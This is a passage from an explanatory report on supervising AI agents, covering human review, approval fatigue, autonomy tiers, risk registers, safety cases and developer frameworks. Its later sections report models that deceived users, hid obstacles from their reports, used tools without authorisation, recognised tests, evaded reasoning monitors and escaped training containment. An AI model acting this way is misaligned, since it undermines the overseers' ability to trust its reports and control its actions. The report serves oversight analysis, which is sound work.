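| The same, if serious errors of process also count as failures | 46.9% | 41.6% |
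| Share of cases reviewed to qualify at 80% | 59.2% | 41.6% |

At the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This supports the Princeton team's finding that a buyer can't infer one from the other.

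The exact difference between the two systems is less certain. The paper's breakdown by verdict implies that Sonnet 5 was correct on about 75% of the second half of the cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%, so their near-tie on the first half was partly luck. The gap in review also narrows to about five points when serious process errors count as failures.

Two other systems show why the final test is useful. GLM-5.2 seemed to need human review of only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% on the new cases, but the lower limit of its estimate was 72.5%, so it failed the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, which left no usable threshold between too little review and full review, so it qualified only with a person checking every case.

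### What the study assumes

No clinician reviewed the agents' results, so the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, regardless of difficulty. By the paper's figures, Sonnet 5's verdict was right in only about 55% of the cases it would have sent for review. To reach 90%, clinicians would have to correct nearly four-fifths of its errors without overturning any correct verdicts. The researchers also calculated how far accuracy after review could fall before each policy failed. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if only 67.7% of reviewed cases ended up right, whereas GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%.

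The target is also very low for medicine. A system that just meets it gets almost one case in four wrong. That might be tolerable for spotting trends in old records, but not for deciding a patient's treatment. At a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of cases. No system could exceed 90%, because the study assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate. Under that assumption, having clinicians review every case would be more accurate than any of the policies that let an agent work alone, but it would take more labour.

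Scale AI has a commercial interest in the method. *Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, presents it as a suite of benchmarks for businesses, with versions for finance and other industries to follow. The company also created the clinical benchmark. Its researchers did, however, report an unfavourable result. They expected a cruder rule, which sends every "too little data" or "ambiguous" verdict to a person, to waste reviewers' time, but on average it sent slightly fewer cases to review than the confidence threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%). A hospital should therefore try simple rules about types of case before it relies on an agent's confidence.

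### Approval fatigue

Reviewers often accept an AI system's answer when they should reject it, which researchers call over-reliance. Chatrath and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that over-reliance was a central failure of human review. They also found that a legal requirement for human oversight can give false assurance if the reviewers can't check the system's answers.

A related problem is approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

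A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

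Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and used the results to justify removing most of the requests from its own product. The testers also had nothing at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and an engineer protecting her own company's database may read more carefully. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. If the hospital's clinicians caught 13.6% of the errors in their 300 results, their review would raise accuracy only from 80% to 82%.

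People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions, such as approving one plan instead of each of its 60 steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although some plan rejections will reflect taste rather than danger.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the results they check. It can also have reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. This takes longer, but a reviewer who has reached a different conclusion has a reason to look again.

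### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

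Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch the serious mistakes. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption also suits coding better than banking, where a wrong payment may go out before anyone steps in.

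The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A developer could test this by giving it tasks that are missing a crucial detail and counting how often it asks.

In a separate sample of Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of the agent's simplest tool calls but only 67% of its most complex ones. One reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. As a result, people watch complex work less closely, even though mistakes are probably more likely there.

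### When there is more work than reviewers can check

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. If a clinician can properly check 60 audits a day, the hospital needs five clinicians to check all 300. If the agent's output triples and the hospital hires nobody, the clinicians can either check a third of the share they checked before (10% instead of 30%, for example) or spend a third as long on each result.

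A software company has already been through something similar. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer finished. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before it takes effect.

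The company reached its goal in ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than these percentages, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end of the period, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

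The company did not withdraw a larger share of its changes afterwards, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. Both results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects and problems that appear later. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so results may differ at other companies.

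Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 software repositories and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for those with signs of AI use was about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

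Findings differ on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

A bank or hospital should work out how much of an agent's work its staff can check before deciding how much to assign it. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

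### Extending autonomy one action at a time

An organisation can extend an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action, according to how easily staff can undo a mistake and how well the agent has done so far.

| Action | If the agent is wrong | At first | After a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an appointment | Staff can usually move it back | Staff approve each change | The agent acts and staff check a sample |
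| Renew a blood-pressure prescription | A pharmacist may notice before the patient takes the drug | A doctor approves each renewal | The agent renews for stable patients and a doctor handles the rest |
| Start a new medicine | The harm may be permanent | The agent suggests and a doctor decides | No change |

An agent's good record with one action is weak evidence that it will perform another well. An agent that has rescheduled 3,000 appointments correctly may still renew prescriptions badly. Utah's pilot divides prescription renewal further, with a separate review for each class of medicine.

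Irreversible actions seem rare enough for people to give them proper attention. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a hospital's agent took irreversible actions at the same rate, a person approving only those would review about one action in 125. The true share in medicine or banking could be much higher, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample and an AI model classified the calls.

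An agent's recorded error rate depends on how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 3,000 renewals wrong, and the doctors approving them have stopped reading closely and notice only 13.6% of the errors. The hospital's records would show about four errors, or 0.14%, although the true rate is 1%. The hospital might then let the agent work alone because its doctors had missed most of the errors. To avoid this, it could have specialists re-examine a random sample of approved renewals without knowing what the first doctor decided.

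READY has not yet been tried on supervision in which a person corrects the agent during a task. The clinical study covered only review after the agent had finished, when testers could replay saved results. A correction during the task may change everything that follows, so testers have to run the agent again under each policy they want to compare.

Anthropic has extended Claude Code's autonomy in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an automated check of the agent's actions in March, as a preview for one type of customer. The check lets routine actions through and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic offered it to all users in July and made it the default on individual and team plans in August, while large organisations still had to opt in. The company still advises people to review high-stakes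 changes to live systems themselves.

### Taking autonomy back

Before an organisation extends an agent's autonomy, it should decide what would lead it to reduce that autonomy, because afterwards it will have come to depend on the time the agent saves. A single serious failure or attempt to get round a restriction should be enough for the organisation to require human approval again for that kind of action while staff investigate.

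Less serious errors need a numerical limit. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a week might expect one of them to be wrong on average. If it restores human approval whenever it finds four or more errors in a week, chance alone will trigger the rule about once a year. If the true error rate rises to five in 1,000, the rule has about a 73% chance of catching the change in the first week, provided staff detect the errors.

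A new model or new tools require new tests, but Chatrath and colleagues point out that some other changes need less work. If a hospital changes only its reliability target or its estimate of the reviewers, it can recalculate the policy from existing results. If it changes the definition of success, it may be able to regrade the saved results. If it starts to serve different kinds of patients, it has to run the agent again, though the researchers leave open how it should detect a gradual change in its patients.

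Claude Code automatically returns to asking for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks are a sensible warning sign, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that the person who receives these requests will approve most of the dangerous ones. In sensitive uses, it would be safer for the agent to stop until someone has read what it was trying to do.

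Taking autonomy back from an agent also requires people who can do the work. A hospital that has halved its pharmacy staff can't easily return to checking every renewal, and the remaining staff may be out of practice. For this reason, the hospital could have staff keep doing some of the work, although it would then save less.

### Agents that are faster or more expert than their supervisors

Some people argue that human supervision can't last, however carefully an organisation arranges it. An agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a person takes to read about one. As agents become more expert, supervisors will also be less able to tell a brilliant answer from a plausible mistake. Review could then do harm. If an agent is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer who substitutes her own judgement is right in 90%, sending her 1,000 cases adds 50 errors.

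An organisation can't assume that adding a human reviewer will improve safety. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Human review may still be worthwhile, since an organisation may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better at a particular case.

Checking an agent's answer is often easier than producing it. A clinician may take an hour to find the right blood test in a long record, but only a minute to confirm that the test the agent cites exists and supports its verdict. This check works when the agent's evidence is complete. If the agent overlooked a second blood test, the clinician would have to search the record herself to find out.

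AI can also help with the checking. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its testers and was not subject to fatigue, but the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it. An AI checker may also miss the same problems as the agent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code, though overloaded teams may simply be more likely to adopt AI review.

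Researchers are also working on scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Researchers hope the judge can recognise a flaw once the opposing system has pointed it out, even if she would never have found it herself. A hospital would need evidence that debate works on its own cases, including those in which the system defending the wrong answer argues better.

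People can stay in control of an agent without following every step. They can set its permissions, approve its plans, and decide on the few irreversible actions. They can also make it wait. If a bank holds large payments for approval, it loses some of the agent's speed, but its employees no longer have to keep up with it. But if nobody available has the expertise to judge an action, and a mistake would be permanent, the bank shouldn't let the agent take that action just because a person approved it.

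## How risk assessment guides development and deployment

To decide what an agent may do, a bank or hospital has to compare very different dangers, such as frequent small overpayments and a rare but ruinous one. Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, estimating how likely and how severe each is, and judging whether they are acceptable. It also guides development, because developers can then try to make the harms that are too likely less likely in the agent's next version.

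### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? An assessment is then a list of scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*:

risk = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

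People often reduce the list to one number by multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding the results, but this average can mislead. Suppose a firm uses one agent to order supplies and another to send payments. On each task, the ordering agent has a 1% chance of losing $100, and the payments agent has a 0.001% chance of losing $100,000. Both lose an average of $1 per task.

If each agent does 10,000 tasks a year, the ordering agent will make about 100 mistakes and lose about $10,000, which the firm can budget for. The payments agent will probably lose nothing, but it has about a 10% chance of losing at least $100,000, which would bankrupt a firm with $50,000 in reserve.

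The two agents therefore need different safeguards. If software blocks the payments agent from sending more than $1,000 at a time, its average loss falls from $1 per task to one cent, even though it makes just as many mistakes. The same limit does nothing for the ordering agent, which has to become more accurate. The agents also need different tests. A few hundred trials will usually reveal a 1% failure rate, but 3,000 trials would miss the payments agent's failure 97% of the time.

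### Rare failures at scale

A failure that is rare on any one task will happen regularly if the agent does enough tasks. The table shows this effect as more firms, or larger ones, use the payments agent.

| Tasks per year | Expected losses of $100,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | practically certain |

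A firm that runs a million tasks a year should expect such a loss about every five weeks. A developer whose customers run 100 million tasks a year should expect nearly three a day, though most of those customers may never have seen one. An organisation should therefore decide how much harm it will accept per year and calculate the permitted failure rate per task from that. It also has to repeat the calculation when it gives an agent more work, even if the agent has not changed.

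### From a list of harms to a decision

Suppose a small bank wants an agent to repair 20,000 failed payments a year, such as those with a mistyped account number.

The bank first identifies what could go wrong. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) set out a method for this in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Two of them developed it at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They start from the actions an agent can take on its own, such as making payments or running code, and consider three ways each could go wrong. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or one of its tools may malfunction. At the bank, the agent could misread an account number, obey an instruction hidden in a payment reference, or receive an out-of-date customer record. The bank records each scenario in a risk register, along with controls that make it less likely or less harmful.

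Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the risk register short, but it could leave out new dangers. Before July 2026, few banks would have listed the risk that agents working on separate tasks could find one another through a shared software service.

Next, the bank decides to tolerate 20 small misdirected payments a year, because it can usually recover the money, but only one loss of $100,000 in 20 years. These limits determine how much testing is needed. Twenty mistakes in a year's 20,000 payments is a rate of one in 1,000, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it causes no more than one large loss in 400,000 payments would take about 1.2 million trials, which is as many failed payments as the bank has in 60 years.

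Since the bank can't run the second test, it restricts the agent with limits it can test in an afternoon. Software will refuse any single payment above $10,000 and stop the agent once it has sent $50,000 in a day. A clerk will handle the remaining payments.

The agent then attempts 3,000 old cases with known answers and sends 12 payments to the wrong account, four times the permitted rate. Nine of the 12 are among the 100 cases that involve joint accounts. The bank can ask the developer to fix the agent's handling of joint accounts or assign those accounts to a clerk. In the other 2,900 cases, the agent makes three mistakes, which is close to the permitted one in 1,000, but its true error rate could still be as high as 0.27%. The bank would also be deciding to exclude joint accounts after seeing these results, so it would have to test the restricted agent on fresh cases.

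Someone then has to decide whether to release the agent, restrict it further or hold it back. That person should have the authority to refuse and should not receive a bonus that depends on the launch. The record of the decision should include the remaining risk and who accepted it.

After release, the bank monitors the agent, and it needs limits on the time taken both to notice a problem and to stop the agent. When an OpenAI model reached the internet during training in September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and a payments agent could do a lot of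 damage in that time.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A new kind of failure may be harder to detect.

Finally, the organisation should update its tests based on what it learns in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It then improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The new tests were probably the most lasting benefit, because OpenAI can use them on later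 models too.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The company had planned to release the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September.

In its internal tests, OpenAI found shortcomings in staying within the authorised scope and in reporting honestly on the work. It had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra for both behaviours. One of OpenAI's deception tests used a broken search tool, and an honest agent would tell the user that it couldn't search.

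*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

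The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

An average score can hide an increase in unauthorised actions. Suppose a new model completes 900 of 1,000 tasks instead of 800, but exceeds its authority in 20 tasks instead of five. It would score higher on a benchmark that measures only completed tasks, but a bank that permits no more than five unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks would reject it. A separate limit for each kind of harm keeps a developer from trading safety for usefulness without noticing.

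Jain's reported remarks include no failure rates or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the model failed or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before seeing the results. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release of its flagship product because of the model's behaviour, which suggests its tests can affect its decisions.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model. Seven weeks after the shelving, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception".

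This result is worrying because poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. However, it compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the new model may still report more honestly than the shelved one. According to thezvi, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Its similar scores on most alignment tests are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than GPT-6 Astra's scores were.

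### Agent Reliability Profiles

A bank can't learn from OpenAI's release decision whether the agent it has built on the model is reliable enough for the bank's work. The September 2026 working draft by Hsu and colleagues proposes a standard document for this purpose, the Agent Reliability Profile. Each profile records a claim that a particular deployed system works reliably, and it specifies the level of autonomy, the setting (the "operational design domain"), the kinds of action and the controls that the claim covers. Because the claim is this specific, a test could show that it is false.

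The draft defines five tiers of autonomy.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the task | The person is already doing the task |
| T1 | Takes single actions at a person's request | The person takes over |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person takes over |
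| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | A person takes over after a handoff |
| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system enters a tested safe state |

A bank that adds an approval button can claim T2 only if its records show that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes change or reject them. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the system counts as T3. This requirement is one of the draft's best ideas, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

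The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record is at the low end, and moving money, changing access permissions and creating further agents are towards the high end. Judged by actions alone, an agent that reads records unsupervised is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. The draft adds that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent much riskier.

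One of its worked examples is an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. The agent operates at T2 and handles only alerts about retail customers that involve rapid movement of funds or "structuring" (splitting up transactions to avoid reporting rules). It may read files, analyse transactions, draft an account of the case and recommend a decision, but it may not close the case, file a report with the authorities, freeze an account or contact the customer. An analyst approves every decision, and the agent can't alter customer data.

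The Profile also sets "floors", conditions the agent must meet however good its average performance is. Here, the agent must not attempt a prohibited filing, case decision or customer contact, or invent facts in a draft. The claim expires after a month, or earlier if the bank makes a material change to the model, tools, controls or types of case.

There are three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does. The overall level is the lowest level of evidence for any part of the claim. If an assessor has tested the agent's permissions but the only evidence for its controls is the bank's paperwork, the whole Profile is Level 1.

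Profiles address unreliability, but the floors can make weak evidence look strong. An agent passes if it attempts nothing prohibited in 100 test runs, although it might still attempt something prohibited in 3% of cases. Ruling out much lower failure rates takes thousands of varied runs, which the bank would have to repeat every month to renew the Profile. Hsu and colleagues list the necessary number of runs as an open question. A Profile should state the failure rate its tests can rule out, so that nobody mistakes a pass based on a few runs for one based on many.

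The proposal still needs trials at real banks. The draft plan starts with a test of the vocabulary, which would check whether two institutions describe the same system in the same words. The next step would not go ahead if Profiles proved too expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions. A Profile doesn't cover fairness, legal compliance or the adequacy of cyber security, so a bank would have to assess those separately.

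### Safety cases

A Profile records what a bank has claimed and tested, while a safety case has to provide an argument that the system is acceptably safe in its context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide what risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed.

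Suppose the bank with the payments agent wants to show that no single incident will cost it more than $100,000. Its argument could rest on three claims:

- software stops the agent once it has sent $50,000 in a day;
- the agent can't change that limit;
- staff will notice a serious fault and stop the agent within two days.

The bank could support the first claim by testing the software, the second by having specialists try to break in, and the third with a surprise drill. The drill could reveal a problem that tests of the agent alone would miss. If staff take three days, the possible loss is $150,000 and the argument fails. The bank then has to lower the daily limit or improve its monitoring.

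On 29 September, the day after news of the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safer training. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company suggested storing records where agents can't alter them and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert occurs. It also recommended thresholds for evaluation awareness that would stop a model from moving to the next stage if it recognises too many of its tests.

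OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so even a perfect safety case under them would not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to customers. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access.

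In a related argument, Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 concluded that Claude Opus 4, a model from earlier that year, posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic based this conclusion on the model's behaviour, its limited ability to hide a harmful plan, and the company's safeguards. The report dealt with deliberate sabotage, so a hospital would learn little from it about how often the model misreads blood tests.

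*Safety cases for frontier AI* covers the companies that develop the most advanced models and excludes those that build products on them. A hospital can use a developer's safety case as evidence, but it has to make its own argument about its patients, tools and staff.

### Capability thresholds and the EU Code

Most developers' safety frameworks are mainly about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm reaches the High level and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm reaches the Critical level and also needs adequate safeguards during development.

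OpenAI gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. An agent's wrong prescription can meet most of these conditions, but it isn't a new kind of risk, because doctors already make the same mistake. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy as a research category, for which the company was still developing tests.

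Dangerous-capability tests also measure what a model can do at its best, while reliability tests measure how often it fails. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, describes evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model that designs a working cyber attack only once in 100 attempts is still a concern, but so is a model that fails once in 100 tasks in a hospital. A model can therefore be below every danger threshold and still be too unreliable to renew prescriptions.

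OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with additional safeguards, although the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for self-improvement. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A framework based only on capability thresholds might not have covered that behavior.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Developers identify and analyse these risks. For each one, they define measurable tiers in advance, usually in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and they may go ahead with development or deployment only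 if they judge the risks acceptable.

In addition to using thresholds, the Code requires developers to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists unreliable performance as a model tendency that can contribute to systemic risk. Unreliability therefore counts if it could help cause a large-scale disaster, but dosage errors at one clinic would normally be outside the Code's scope.

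OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies the company's approach to the EU rules and to California's law on frontier AI. It covers catastrophic and systemic risks. The Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, according to OpenAI (2026).

| Approach | What it assesses | Ordinary unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities that could cause severe harm | Mostly outside its scope |
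| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks from the most advanced models | Covered if it contributes to a systemic risk |
| Safety case | Whatever claim its writers choose | Covered if the claim includes it |
| Agent Reliability Profile | One deployed agent and its limits | Its main subject |

A bank shouldn't treat a supplier's compliance with the first two as evidence that an agent is reliable.

### Made-up probabilities

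Critics can fairly say that many of the numbers in risk assessments are guesses. Nobody knows, for example, how often a hidden instruction will fool a new agent, and a precise-looking figure can make a guess seem like a measurement.

A bank may not need to know the exact probability of a successful attack to make a good decision. Suppose an attack on its payments agent would cost $100,000 without a payment limit and $10,000 with one, so the limit saves $90,000 per successful attack. If the limit costs $20,000 a year in clerks' time, it pays for itself when attacks succeed more than once in 90,000 payments, or about once every four and a half years. The bank's experts may disagree about whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 20,000, but the limit is worthwhile either way.

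If the plausible rates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the bank knows it needs to investigate the rate further. It may also choose the limit because it couldn't survive the larger loss. An organisation that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to decide whether to deploy the agent, and its assumptions will be harder for others to challenge.

### Developers judging themselves

A developer chooses most of its own tests, decides what counts as a pass, and earns money if the model is released. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These bodies can overrule a product team, but they belong to the same organisation.

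A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to broad claims about alignment that OpenAI and Anthropic base on tests of everyday tasks. The criticism is sound, because good behaviour in an office simulation is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could seize much greater powers. It applies less to a narrow claim, such as one about how often an agent makes an unauthorised payment in a particular kind of office task.

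Outside evaluators can find what a developer overlooked or preferred not to emphasise. UK AISI and the safety company Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, and AISI's results on supply-chain attacks were much less favourable than OpenAI's own. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed with its main conclusion, though not with every part of the argument.

Their independence has limits. AISI doesn't need OpenAI's business, but it depends on developers for early access to their models. METR had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Private assessors would have a conflict of interest if the companies they assessed also paid them. Hsu and colleagues don't specify who would qualify as an independent assessor or which rules on conflicts of interest would apply. A hospital or bank can do some of the checking itself by keeping a set of test cases that its supplier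 has never seen.

### Limits under competition

A developer that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were then preparing to go public. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce any change and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

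Despite competition, OpenAI held back its largest training runs after the Hugging Face incident until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted the main one on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Setting requirements for restarting makes it harder for a company to resume just because a rival has released something.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits and show that they have sufficient safeguards before exceeding them. One reason it gave was the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common standards would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind if its rivals also followed them. OpenAI left open how anyone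 would enforce the limits.

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, so it couldn't replace the kind of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

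Hospitals and banks can set their own limits whatever their suppliers do. They should write these limits down before they see a new model's results, and require someone outside the project to approve any change to them. If the new model fails, they can keep using the old one for as long as the supplier offers it.

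## The high-capability scenarios regulators prepare for

Regulators have to write rules for agents that may not exist until the rules take effect, so they can't test them the way a bank can test the agents it uses today. Nobody can forecast those agents with much confidence either, so several governments use scenario planning, in which they describe a few different futures and check whether their policies would work in each one.

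### What scenarios are for

A scenario describes something that could plausibly happen, without giving its probability, and it can be useful even if it never comes true. A forecast does give a probability, and later evidence can show that the forecaster was too confident.

For example, a regulator with ten investigators who each handle 50 complaints about AI agents a year could cope with 500 complaints but not with 5,000. It should have a faster way of sorting complaints ready, even if it doesn't know which number is more likely.

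*Annex I* explains how the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, built its scenarios. Staff played the parts of people and organisations that agents might affect, and interviewed academics, interest groups and companies. They then looked for variables that were uncertain, important and independent of each other. The final candidates were agent capability, extent of adoption and market diversity. Staff drafted four scenarios for each pair of variables and kept the set based on capability and adoption. The ICO published the scenarios in January 2026. They describe possible situations two to five years ahead, between 2028 and 2031.

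Without probabilities, a regulator can't calculate how much of its budget to spend preparing for each future, but it can still prioritize measures that would help in several of them.

### Four futures for agents

The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* gives a name to each combination of its two variables.

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
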